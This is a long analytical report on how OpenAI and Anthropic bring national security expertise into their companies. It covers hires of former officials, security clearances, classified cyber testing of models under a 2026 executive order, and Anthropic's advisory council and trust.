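Baker's team also recruits for broader advice. In June 2026 it posted a job advertisement, OpenAI's *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026), for a technical adviser who would connect the team with seven others, including Research, Legal and Preparedness (which assesses whether models have dangerous capabilities). The adviser would turn technical findings into memos, briefs and material for internal decisions.

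Surprisingly, OpenAI requires credibility among AI safety researchers for this job but lists national security experience only as "a significant plus". Baker's team apparently had enough people who knew the government but lacked someone the researchers would listen to. This fits the Institute for Law & AI's finding that specialists from the two fields need a shared technical language before they can help each other. Still, about half of the eight duties in the advertisement concern people outside OpenAI, such as policymakers, think tanks and government AI institutes.

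Another job on Baker's team, *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, shows the limits of the team's influence more clearly. The lead would manage relations with the government agencies that test how well OpenAI's models can attack computer systems. OpenAI prefers someone with a Top Secret clearance that also covers especially sensitive intelligence, and offers $252,000 to $342,000, more than nearly all federal officials earn. The findings are meant to inform safeguards, research and product decisions, but OpenAI's technical staff will often design, run and interpret the tests. A former official in this job would therefore have a strong say in what OpenAI promises the government but rather less in what the company concludes about its own model.

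The duties in these three advertisements are to advise, coordinate and steer projects through review, and include no power to stop a release. Security staff therefore have to persuade colleagues, many of whom they cannot tell everything they know. Mulligan has said that roughly half of OpenAI's research team are not US persons, according to ClearanceJobs. An adviser who has learned from secret intelligence that a capability is dangerous can recommend a safeguard, but can't explain the reason to a researcher who lacks a clearance and a need to know. Researchers, whose work largely involves demanding evidence, have to take such recommendations on trust.

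OpenAI also hires people for national security work that has no policy function. Its *Strategic Delivery Lead, DoW CDAO*, for instance, helps the Pentagon's AI office put models into use. Whoever takes the job will learn a great deal about the military and will work with Research and Engineering, but those teams would receive that knowledge as a customer's requirements rather than as a warning.

### Who was teaching whom

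The moderator at Aspen asked Mulligan whether officials understood AI. She spoke partly about her own company, saying security thinking was "not native in these companies" and that "we've spent a lot of time" on improving "the understanding here". The examples she then gave were all of teaching or selling to the government, although her description sounds like an effort to educate OpenAI's staff.

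She described demonstrations designed to show people what a jump in a model's abilities meant for them. One was about developing drones and another about geospatial intelligence, the analysis of satellite images and maps. Others showed how AI could take over the tedious parts of a government cybersecurity job. At a later conference, she said OpenAI was creating custom training "for the national security community" so that its members could see the risks and opportunities for themselves.

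OpenAI also ran a war game at Aspen before the forum's main programme began. Mulligan didn't say who took part, but people who attend the forum are mostly current and former officials and those who deal with them. She mentioned the game in reply to Emma Belcher, the president of Plowshares, which works to reduce the threat from nuclear weapons. Belcher had asked about studies in which war games that relied on AI escalated to nuclear use. Mulligan said that OpenAI's game had not ended that way and that she did not know the studies. One game without a nuclear war is weak evidence against a tendency to escalate, which would only show up over many games. A widely reported study from January 2024 had used OpenAI's own GPT-4, so someone at the company could usefully have told her about it.

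Baker has been taking OpenAI engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to explain the technical facts to policymakers, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI*. The visits are meant to inform officials, but an engineer who spends a day answering their questions probably also learns more about what worries them. OpenAI's classified briefing for House committee staff in April 2026, on recent models and their implications for the security of critical infrastructure, was plainly for Congress's benefit (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026)).

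The clearest examples of security staff briefing colleagues come from the week of OpenAI's Pentagon contract in early 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that Baker and Mulligan spoke at an all-staff meeting on 27 February, a few hours before Altman announced the agreement. Leaders told employees that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for them. They also acknowledged the argument that national security officers "can't do their jobs" unless they can spy abroad, and mentioned reports that China was using AI to target dissidents overseas.

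Many employees were still unhappy after the announcement. Mulligan, Altman and Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, explained the contract to them in more detail, according to The Information. Mulligan told Noam Brown, a well-known researcher at the company, that the contract did not cover intelligence agencies' work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert action and secret intelligence gathering (Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026)). A company needs someone like Mulligan for such questions, because few machine-learning researchers would have known to ask about Title 50.

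These briefings were informative, but they were also meant to win staff over to a decision that the leadership had made or was about to make. It would have been more impressive if OpenAI's researchers had learned about Title 50 when the company had no contract to defend.

### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, to serve part-time and advise it on adopting new technology. They joined a new unit called Detachment 201. The four were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

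The Army set up the detachment to educate itself, but OpenAI could also learn from it. Weil was in charge of the company's products, so what he learned about how soldiers work could influence them directly, without going through a policy team. But a part-time adviser to generals sees only a small part of the Army, and Weil also had a large company to help run.

The obvious objection was that the executives would be advising a customer of their own industry. OpenAI announced its $200 million Pentagon contract three days after the ceremony. The Army replied that the new officers would not decide on contracts and that it would keep them away from matters involving their employers. The timing does not prove impropriety, because the contract came from the Pentagon's AI office rather than the Army, and negotiations must have begun well before Weil became an officer.

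The Army's answer deals with favouritism in awarding contracts, the crudest form of the problem. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, who praised the detachment at Aspen, said its officers would help the Army work out "what are the requirements and what can the capability be". Whoever helps to write the requirements influences which products can meet them. An honest officer who knows OpenAI's models better than its competitors' may still describe the Army's needs in terms that suit those models. Barring him from the final decision would do little to prevent this, and he would have little left to do if he couldn't work on the requirements.

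### Access or knowledge?

Critics make a similar complaint about people moving in the other direction, suspecting that OpenAI hires former officials for their contacts. Jacobin's *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?* counts over a dozen government insiders from both parties at the company and accuses them of helping it profit from the Trump administration's defence spending. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* opposed Nakasone's appointment in 2024, blaming the movement of senior officials into private industry for conflicts of interest and enormous contracts.

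The Revolving Door Project has found more than 100 senior members of the Biden administration who went to companies in the AI industry. It thinks the companies are preparing for a future Democratic government, in which these people could return to power. The count is broad, covering officials from every part of the executive branch and companies as large as Amazon and Meta. Senior officials have to work somewhere after an election, so it's hard to say whether AI companies hired an unusual number without knowing how many went to banks and law firms.

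OpenAI's stated reasons for the hires concern knowledge. Nakasone would help protect the company from attackers, and Driscoll would help it understand what armies need. These statements are also weak evidence of whether OpenAI wanted their knowledge or their contacts, since no company would announce that it had hired a general for his contacts.

Events after the 2024 election are better evidence that Mulligan and Baker offered more than contacts, which should have lost most of their value when the Democrats left office. Mulligan described part of this loss at Aspen, saying that OpenAI and its competitors had spent a long time educating senior officials who then left, and had to start again with "a whole new cast of characters". Yet OpenAI kept both women in charge of its national security work and won its first large Pentagon contract under the new administration. The same office signed up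 OpenAI's main competitors that summer, so the contract was hardly a special favour. Anthropic's experience also suggests that hiring former officials can be a poor way to gain access. Its Biden-era recruits aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, and the company went looking for a Republican to run its government relations.

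Driscoll's appointment fits the critics' theory better. He resigned from the Army in September 2026, according to Mint's *Who is Dan Driscoll?*, and joined OpenAI about two months later. He used to advise Vice President Vance, and he was in charge of the Army when it made OpenAI's product chief an officer. Critics have this kind of sequence in mind, though it doesn't show that anyone acted improperly. His contacts are also of limited use, because he left after months of tension with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and US law generally forbids someone who held his rank to approach their old department on an employer's behalf for at least a year. The law does allow him to advise OpenAI.

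For jobs like his, access and knowledge are difficult to separate. Someone who can tell an engineer which Pentagon office would pay for a tool to process medical records usually knows this because they know the people there. The overlap is much smaller for weapons specialists, who are useful to an AI company even without access to officials. Mulligan, Baker and Driscoll are all experts on policy and military customers, the kind of expertise for which suspicion about access is hardest to disprove.

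## Security clearances and classified work at OpenAI

OpenAI can hire former Pentagon officials, but only the government can allow its researchers to read classified reports. The government decides this person by person, for particular work, after an investigation that usually takes months. Until 2026, this restriction mattered mainly to the part of the company that sold to the government. Then the government began to test in secret how well AI models can attack computers, and the results may concern any powerful model, including those OpenAI sells to the public.

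### From contract to clearance

The process starts with a contract in which the sponsoring agency specifies the work's classification level and where employees may handle classified information.

The government then examines the company. OpenAI has to sign a security agreement, appoint a security officer and disclose its foreign owners, lenders and directors, since an influential investor could pressure its managers. A few people in key posts, including the most senior manager responsible, need personal clearances before the company gets its facility clearance.

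After that, the company can nominate only the employees needed for the work. Federal rules require contractors to keep the number to a minimum and forbid them to build up a pool of cleared employees for later use. This is the main reason OpenAI can't have its researchers cleared as a precaution.

Each nominee fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview the nominee and people who know them. Cannabis use is a common problem for Californians because it is legal in their state but illegal under federal law.

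Officials then use 13 published guidelines to decide whether the person is eligible. One covers foreign influence. A researcher who became a citizen last year and whose parents live in Shanghai may apply, but officials will ask whether the Chinese government could pressure her through her parents.

A Top Secret clearance alone doesn't give access to the most sensitive material. Intelligence that could expose a source or a method is called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and the agency in charge approves each person who sees it, sometimes after a polygraph test. The agency briefs the people it approves, has them sign a lifelong secrecy agreement and debriefs them when they leave.

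The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts most of the investigations. In early 2025, initial Top Secret cases averaged about eight months from application to decision, excluding the slowest tenth. Secret cases were considerably quicker, and some applicants get an interim clearance while they wait. The agency has been working through its backlog, so the wait may be shorter now. But eight months is a long time at a company that releases a new model every few months, and admission to a particular programme takes additional time.

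### Who could be told, in a team of 100

Mulligan said that roughly half of OpenAI's research team are not US persons, which allows a rough estimate of how many researchers could be given classified information. In a team of 100, about 50 would be US persons, but some of those would be green card holders, who ordinarily can't get a clearance. Assuming four in five of the US persons are citizens, 40 people could apply for one.

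Far fewer would do so. Suppose a contract requires ten researchers, all ten pass, and the agency admits them all to the programme.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Research team | 100 |
| US persons, by Mulligan's estimate | 50 |
| Citizens, if four in five US persons are citizens | 40 |
| Researchers whom the contract requires | 10 |
| People who could be told a classified test result | 10 |

In this example the contract requires only ten researchers, and would do so even if all 100 were American. Citizenship restricts who those ten can be. If the researcher who best understands how the model writes attack code is as likely to be foreign as anyone else on the team, there is a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI can't nominate them.

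If ten people in a team of 100 are cleared, only 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues, fewer than 1 per cent, can discuss the result. If a manager picked ten people for a project on safeguards without regard to clearances, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them knew the result. A sensible manager would include a cleared person, but the cleared people may already be busy with the government contract.

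All of this assumes that the agency keeps the result secret. If it released an unclassified version, all 100 could hear it.

### The first model on a classified computer

OpenAI's first large classified project was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons in New Mexico. Under an agreement announced in January 2025, OpenAI was to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips that Los Alamos shares with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The laboratory wanted the model for national security research, and OpenAI said it wanted to support work to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to The Washington Times.

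At the conference ClearanceJobs covered, Mulligan said OpenAI chose to start with the national laboratories because "they were ready". She said the company went from signing the contract to running a full-scale model on supercomputers within months, a speed she called unheard of in government.

That is faster than many individual clearances. The laboratory probably moved so quickly because it already had guarded buildings, a classified network and thousands of cleared staff, so OpenAI had to supply little more than the model weights and a few people who knew how to run them. A company that had to build its own secure site first would have taken much longer.

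When OpenAI announced the agreement, it said that its own researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and that it would review the proposed uses carefully. It therefore had, or expected soon to have, some cleared researchers in early 2025, but it didn't name them or say how many there were.

OpenAI probably learned less from Los Alamos than the laboratory learned from OpenAI. When a customer uses ChatGPT over the internet, OpenAI can look for misuse and see where the model fails. On a classified network, the scientists' questions and the model's answers stay on that network. Only OpenAI's cleared researchers could see how well the model performed on weapons physics, and they could tell their colleagues only what the laboratory agreed to release.

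### The Industrial Security team

"Industrial security" is the US government's term for protecting secrets it entrusts to companies. OpenAI now has a team of that name, and two of the company's job advertisements describe what the team does.

OpenAI's advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* seeks an administrator to take employees through the clearance process, from first form to final debriefing. The specialist would check existing clearances, nominate people for access to particular programmes, arrange visits to government sites and keep records in the government's databases. OpenAI describes the workload as a "high-volume operational queue" and wants procedures that reduce the backlog. The rules forbid keeping a reserve of cleared employees, so a long queue suggests a good deal of classified work, although advertisements for such jobs tend to use this sort of language anyway.

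The specialist would also guide employees through "reportable events". People with access to secrets have to tell the government about most private foreign travel and about close personal ties to foreigners. Ordinary contact at work doesn't normally count, but a cleared engineer who starts dating a French colleague must report the relationship. This comes up more often at a company with so many foreign researchers than at a maker of fighter aircraft.

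The other, more senior job is OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC*. It combines two contractor posts, one responsible for the security of intelligence material and the other for the security of special programmes. This person would help to build secure facilities and get government approval for them, support a programme for detecting insiders who might leak or steal, and develop advanced security training. The work covers several locations, including Washington and San Francisco. Many of the researchers work in San Francisco, and without an approved room nearby they would have to fly elsewhere to read a secret document.

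OpenAI expects applicants for both jobs to have clearances already. It asks the specialist for Top Secret eligibility and current access to SCI, and the senior officer for the same plus a full-scope polygraph, which covers private conduct as well as espionage. In practice, nearly all the people who qualify will come from intelligence agencies, the armed forces or defence contractors. OpenAI prefers experience in AI or a similar fast-moving field for the senior job, but doesn't ask for it in the specialist advertisement. The specialist job pays $126,000 to $175,000 and the senior job $182,700 to $247,500.

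Staff like these know how to handle secrets, which is a narrower skill than any of the three kinds of national security expertise. They can tell an engineer where to leave her phone before a classified meeting. They probably can't tell her whether a foreign intelligence service is likely to approach her, and they are even less likely to know whether the model's advice about a virus is correct. But without these staff, experts on those questions would have nowhere to discuss them.

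### Executive Order 14409

At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025, Mulligan said the government needed to be able to "see under the hood" of the most advanced models before release. She said this was "not routinized" and had so far happened only when somebody like her or Tarun Chhabra told colleagues that they would have to talk to the national security community.

President Trump tried to make it routine with an order signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up, among other things and in consultation with others, a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's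 director decides which models qualify.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model in development would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

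Much of the rest is secret or at least unpublished. The order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities, and Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, expects the definition to come out of the classified process. In August the White House announced that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later Axios reported that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, writes that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

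Developers need cleared staff because the government shares its assessments with them only "as appropriate", though the order doesn't require them to employ anyone with a clearance. The order's next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director but doesn't make clear which determination it means. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office reads it as including the decision on when to share assessments. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers may or may not hear the result. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, adds in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that those without clearances may never hear it.

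A company with no cleared staff could therefore submit its model and learn at most that the model is covered. It couldn't ask which attacks the model had carried out, dispute the method or find out whether a new safeguard had solved the problem. A developer that wants to understand the government's view of its model before release needs cleared employees before the test begins, because at the 2025 pace a Top Secret clearance takes about eight times as long as the 30-day review.

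OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion. In its advertisement for a cyber evaluation lead, OpenAI says it created the job in response to the government's plans for security testing and classified benchmarking. The Industrial Security team supports government customers, whereas the evaluation lead will handle tests of models that may be released to the public.

This gives established contractors an advantage. OpenAI has classified work at Los Alamos and a team to manage clearances. A smaller developer that sells only to businesses would need an agency to sponsor it for the testing alone.

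### How voluntary is the testing?

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that the NSA can label any company's product a covered frontier model. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. He is right about models already on sale, which the agency can test as any other customer could. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without the developer's help. The order also attaches no penalty to the label.

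Developers may still doubt that they can safely refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA also intends to test widely. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on a panel that "we want access to all the models", but he wouldn't name the companies taking part (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026)).

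Participation also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and it warns that federal systems holding these details could attract attackers. During the 30-day review, submitted models would reportedly sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees would have limited access (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026)). If this is right, some of the people who built a model may be unable to use it for a month. Fortune was relying on Axios, and nobody outside can check the claim because the framework is unpublished.

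Security is one argument for such limits, since companies often use their most powerful models internally for some time before selling them. But engineers find many of a model's faults by using it, so a month of restricted access could delay them in finding problems that the government's test doesn't cover.

### What cleared employees can't tell their colleagues

If the NSA found that a new model could break into a particular controller used in water plants, it might keep the finding secret because disclosure would reveal a flaw that the owners haven't fixed. Hickok dislikes the secrecy overall but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

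Back at the office, OpenAI's cleared lead can perhaps recommend stricter limits on questions about industrial equipment, but she can't name the controller. The engineers who design the safeguards therefore have to guess how much to block. They could leave the weakness in place, or make the model refuse to help plant engineers with ordinary maintenance. They can't check their fix because they don't have the test. The lead can send a revised model back to the agency, but she might get another answer that she can't pass on.

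OpenAI expects the lead to work out with the government how to share information, but leaves much of the interpretation of test results to its technical staff. They can interpret the results of a classified test only if they have clearances and, for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), only if the agency has granted them access. Otherwise, the person who could see the most of the results would be someone whose main job is managing relations with the government.

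A secret test is also harder to correct. Benchmarks for AI models often contain mistakes, such as questions with wrong answers or tasks a model can pass by a trick, and outside researchers usually find them by reading the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the government could designate a harmless model and needlessly delay its release, or could miss a dangerous one. The researchers who trained the model would be the most likely to notice either error, but most of them couldn't see the evidence.

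Defence contractors, too, have always had both cleared and uncleared employees, and they often handle this by putting a secret project in a separate building with its own staff. That works for a radar that only the air force will buy, but poorly for a general-purpose model, because the government and the public use the same weights, and hundreds of people with no reason to enter the secure building help train them.

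### Remedies

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These are non-profits, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that already do classified work and face restrictions on working for anyone else. A centre would run the classified tests in a secure computing environment and report, for each threshold, whether the model exceeds it, doesn't exceed it or the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still decide. The Federation suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, as a starting point until the Pentagon makes a formal estimate.

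This would let a second group of experts catch the agency's mistakes, which is valuable. But it would do little for OpenAI's engineers, because the centre's classified report would go to the government rather than to the developer. The memo's other proposal would help uncleared people more. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners after a public comment period, so that firms could see why the government had accepted or rejected them.

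A simpler remedy would be an unclassified summary of each result. Intelligence agencies already write reports in two versions, leaving sources and methods out of the one for wider circulation. The NSA could tell a developer that its model completes a certain type of attack at a certain level of difficulty without naming the target. The words "as appropriate" allow the government to do this but don't require it to, and Hickok complains that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary even for Congress.

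OpenAI can also run its own unclassified cyber tests, which all its researchers may read regardless of citizenship. These tests can't show exactly what the NSA measures. But if employees with clearances found that the two sets of results usually agreed, they could, with the NSA's permission, tell their colleagues to rely on the unclassified results.

Until 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also published its findings. Senator Ted Budd wrote that officials had reportedly directed it to stop. By November the centre had a new name and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, a third of the lowest first-year figure in the Federation's plan. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

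## Anthropic's head of national security and its council of former officials

Anthropic employed Michael Sellitto, a former White House security official, before OpenAI hired Katrina Mulligan. He was Anthropic's Head of Geopolitics and Security by December 2023, according to SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI. In 2025 the company hired Tarun Chhabra from the National Security Council and appointed eleven former officials and politicians as outside advisers.

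### Who was there before 2025

Sellitto had worked on cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council from 2015 to 2018, and before that at the State Department, including some time in the counterterrorism bureau (Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto*). He then helped to start Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, so he knew AI researchers as well as officials. The staff directory entry *Michael Sellitto*, on The Org, dates his arrival at Anthropic to June 2022, when the company was 16 months old. That date may be wrong, because the entry also gives him the same title for the whole period, and he did not yet have that title in December 2023.

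His closest counterpart at OpenAI was Anna Makanju rather than Mulligan. Like him, she had come from the National Security Council and dealt with international policy rather than military contracts.

Anthropic also had Jason Matheny, one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. He had directed IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, which he ran. At the start of 2024, both companies had a few people from the national security community in jobs concerned with policy or oversight.

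Anthropic's top managers still came mostly from commercial technology. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes leaders who came from companies like Netflix, Instagram and Stripe. The new head of information security came from Netflix, while OpenAI had hired its own from Palantir, a Pentagon supplier.

### Tarun Chhabra

Chhabra worked at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025, coordinating American strategy for competing with China in technology. He led policy development on export controls, investment restrictions and data security, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Earlier he had written speeches for a secretary of defense. By July 2025, less than six months after the Biden administration ended, he was Anthropic's head of national security.

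OpenAI's recruits Mulligan and Sasha Baker understood the Pentagon as a customer, while Chhabra had spent four years working on which technologies China wanted and how the United States could keep China from getting them. His knowledge overlaps with knowledge of foreign threats, but it is still knowledge of policy, and a counterintelligence officer would know more about how a Chinese agency recruits an engineer.

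Anthropic hired other Biden officials that year. The Daily Beast's partisan *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* also names Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy at the White House, and Benjamin Merkel, who had handled its relations with the Senate. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, became an outside adviser to the company. Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Council, leads the part of the public-sector business that serves civilian federal agencies, and seems to run sales to them (CSET's *Joel Meyer*). Anthropic thus separates policy work from work with customers, as OpenAI does.

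When somebody at the Aspen Security Forum asked Chhabra about AI and children, he said the subject was well beyond him. But he thought companies in general should spend money on hiring the best experts in a field, such as economists who study the effect on jobs, so that they can work with the technology and find out what it will mean. Many people who study such fields "don't know the technology well enough", he said, and he didn't see how they could.

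A practical reason for this is that a specialist can test models more thoroughly from inside the company. Suppose a specialist in terrorism tests the public version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The company may be about to replace that version, and its safeguards may block the answers she needs to judge. Inside the company, she could try the next model with the safeguards off and ask the person who trained it why it answered as it did.

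Chhabra included national security in his list of fields that AI will transform, so he presumably meant the approach to apply there too, but he gave no example. The approach also starts by teaching the expert about the model, so engineers learn about terrorism only if the expert's findings reach them. And he wanted companies to discuss AI's effects openly, which is easier for an economist than for someone who used to read classified reports.

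Chhabra said at Aspen that AI companies have safeguards teams watching how adversaries try to use their models, and that companies need to share what they learn with the government. An engineer on such a team may learn things about a foreign hacking group that officials don't yet know.

Chhabra's job is mostly external. In a job advertisement for a manager to work alongside him, Anthropic says that the head of national security policy concentrates on external engagements, strategic positioning and final decisions, while the manager runs the team from day to day. Anthropic also promises the manager "tutelage" from the head, a rare written commitment by an AI company to teach an employee about national security, though applicants must already have a deep understanding of the subject.

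### The advisory council

Anthropic (2025) announced an eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025. The table groups the members by the part of their career that best explains their appointment, although several would fit in more than one group.

| Background | Member | Former post | Other positions in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Roy Blunt | Republican senator, on the intelligence committee | Board of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company |
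| Congress | Jon Tester | Democratic senator, chairman of the subcommittee on defence spending | Political analyst at MSNBC |
| Congress | Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Head of the think tank CNAS; Anthropic trustee |
| Congress | Josh Hodges | National security adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson | US-China commission; VEON, a telecoms company |
| Congress | Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer | US-China commission; Hoover Institution |
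| Defence | Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense | Head of Spirit AeroSystems; board of Leidos |
| Intelligence | David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Lecturer at Yale Law School |
| Intelligence | Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency | – |
| Nuclear security | Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under Trump | Head of Wolverine Global |
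| Nuclear security | Jill Hruby | Head of the same agency under Biden | – |
| Law | Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | – |

Seven of the eleven mainly know policy, law or military customers. Cohen and Luber know foreign threats. Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby ran the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, and Anthropic was already working with that agency on safeguards. Judging by Anthropic's descriptions, none of the eleven has a background in biological or chemical weapons.

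The council is carefully balanced between the parties. Going by the presidents and politicians they served, five members are Republicans and five are Democrats, while Luber, a civil servant for 38 years, counts as neither. Anthropic had reason to want this balance, since Varnham O'Regan reported that its Biden-era hires had annoyed Trump officials.

Anthropic asked the council to help identify and develop uses of AI that strengthen the United States and its close allies, in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. The council is also meant to deepen the company's partnerships with public bodies and support industry standards that encourage a "race to the top", Anthropic's term for competition among companies to behave more responsibly.

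The list does not include teaching Anthropic's employees about national security, reviewing new models before release, or protecting the company from spies, though Luber would be an obvious person to ask about the last. The rest of the announcement is mostly about government customers. Anthropic said it had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, had supplied Claude to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore and was offering it to all three branches of government for $1. It also said that government experts had tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

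Members could still teach employees something along the way. Cohen could tell an engineer designing a tool for intelligence analysts that analysts need to see the source of each claim, and she would remember this for the next tool. But she would have learned it because Anthropic wanted to sell to the CIA. The council gives her no particular reason to ask Cohen, who once ran the Treasury's work on terrorist finance, whether a new model would help a terrorist group move money.

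The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* suggests that Anthropic recruited people from the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to obtain computing hardware as well as political support. The political motive is plausible, but the hardware motive is much more speculative, since the two members from the Energy Department had run the department's nuclear weapons agency and Anthropic gave the council no task involving chips.

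### What an adviser can do that an employee can't, and the reverse

An adviser has far less time. Anthropic does not appear to have published how often the council meets. If it met for one day every three months and each member spent another day preparing for each meeting, each would give Anthropic eight days a year. All eleven together would give 88, well under half of a full-time employee's working year. Eight days may be too high an estimate, since Shanahan was running an aircraft parts manufacturer and sitting on two other boards when he joined.

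Employees can also use models before the public does, and they hear about problems informally from colleagues. It is not publicly known whether council members can try unreleased models. If they can't, the council has the problem Chhabra described at Aspen, where experts know their field but not the technology.

Advisers also have less say than Chhabra, who makes final decisions for his team. Anthropic gave the council no power to approve or stop anything. Its members can urge the company to consult the government about a new model, as Chhabra does, only if someone at Anthropic first tells them about the model.

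An outsider can, at least in principle, disagree with the company more safely than an employee can, because it doesn't control their career. Employees also usually own shares or options. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, reports that the company's finance chief received options on 14 million shares when he joined in 2024. Someone with such a stake loses money if the company delays a profitable release for security reasons. Neither Chhabra's pay nor any payment to the council is public, so it's impossible to say whether council members have a similar interest.

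The council's members have other interests. Shanahan sat on the board of Leidos, a large Pentagon contractor that could be Anthropic's customer or its competitor. Hodges and Kuiken were members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In February 2026 the commission listed Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, as a witness under both his Hoover Institution and Anthropic titles (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026)). He had argued at Aspen for export controls on China. Anthropic had disclosed the two advisers' connection to the commission when it announced the council, but a commissioner who advises a company will find it harder to question that company's witness.

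These people are connected in other ways too. Kuiken held the same Hoover fellowship as Chhabra, and Sellitto is an adjunct fellow at CNAS, which Fontaine runs (CNAS's *Michael Sellitto*). Anthropic's policy staff could probably have called several of the council's members without setting it up, so for those members it mainly made the relationship formal and visible. The two former heads of the nuclear agency may have been more useful additions.

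Nothing about the council's work since then appears to be public, including any agenda, recommendation or decision that Anthropic attributes to its advice. Such bodies normally give advice in private, and advisers may speak more frankly if nobody publishes what they say. But outsiders can't tell whether the council is busy or has never met. A former acting defense secretary was among Anthropic's advisers when the Pentagon blacklisted its technology in early 2026, but it isn't known whether anyone consulted him.

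Anthropic also said in August 2025 that it would name more council members in the coming months. More than a year later, it does not seem to have named any or announced any departures.

### Trustees and directors

Anthropic's trustees have more power than its council. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with expertise in fields that include AI safety and national security. The trust holds a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, though a board it had chosen could.

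Richard Fontaine joined the trust in June 2025, about 18 months after Matheny left. He had worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress, and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon (Anthropic). He is the only person on both the trust and the council. The two roles could conflict, because he helps Anthropic find government uses for its models as a council member and is supposed to help hold it to its mission as a trustee. If a spy agency wanted a lucrative but risky tool, he might recommend the project in his first role and later have to worry about it in his second.

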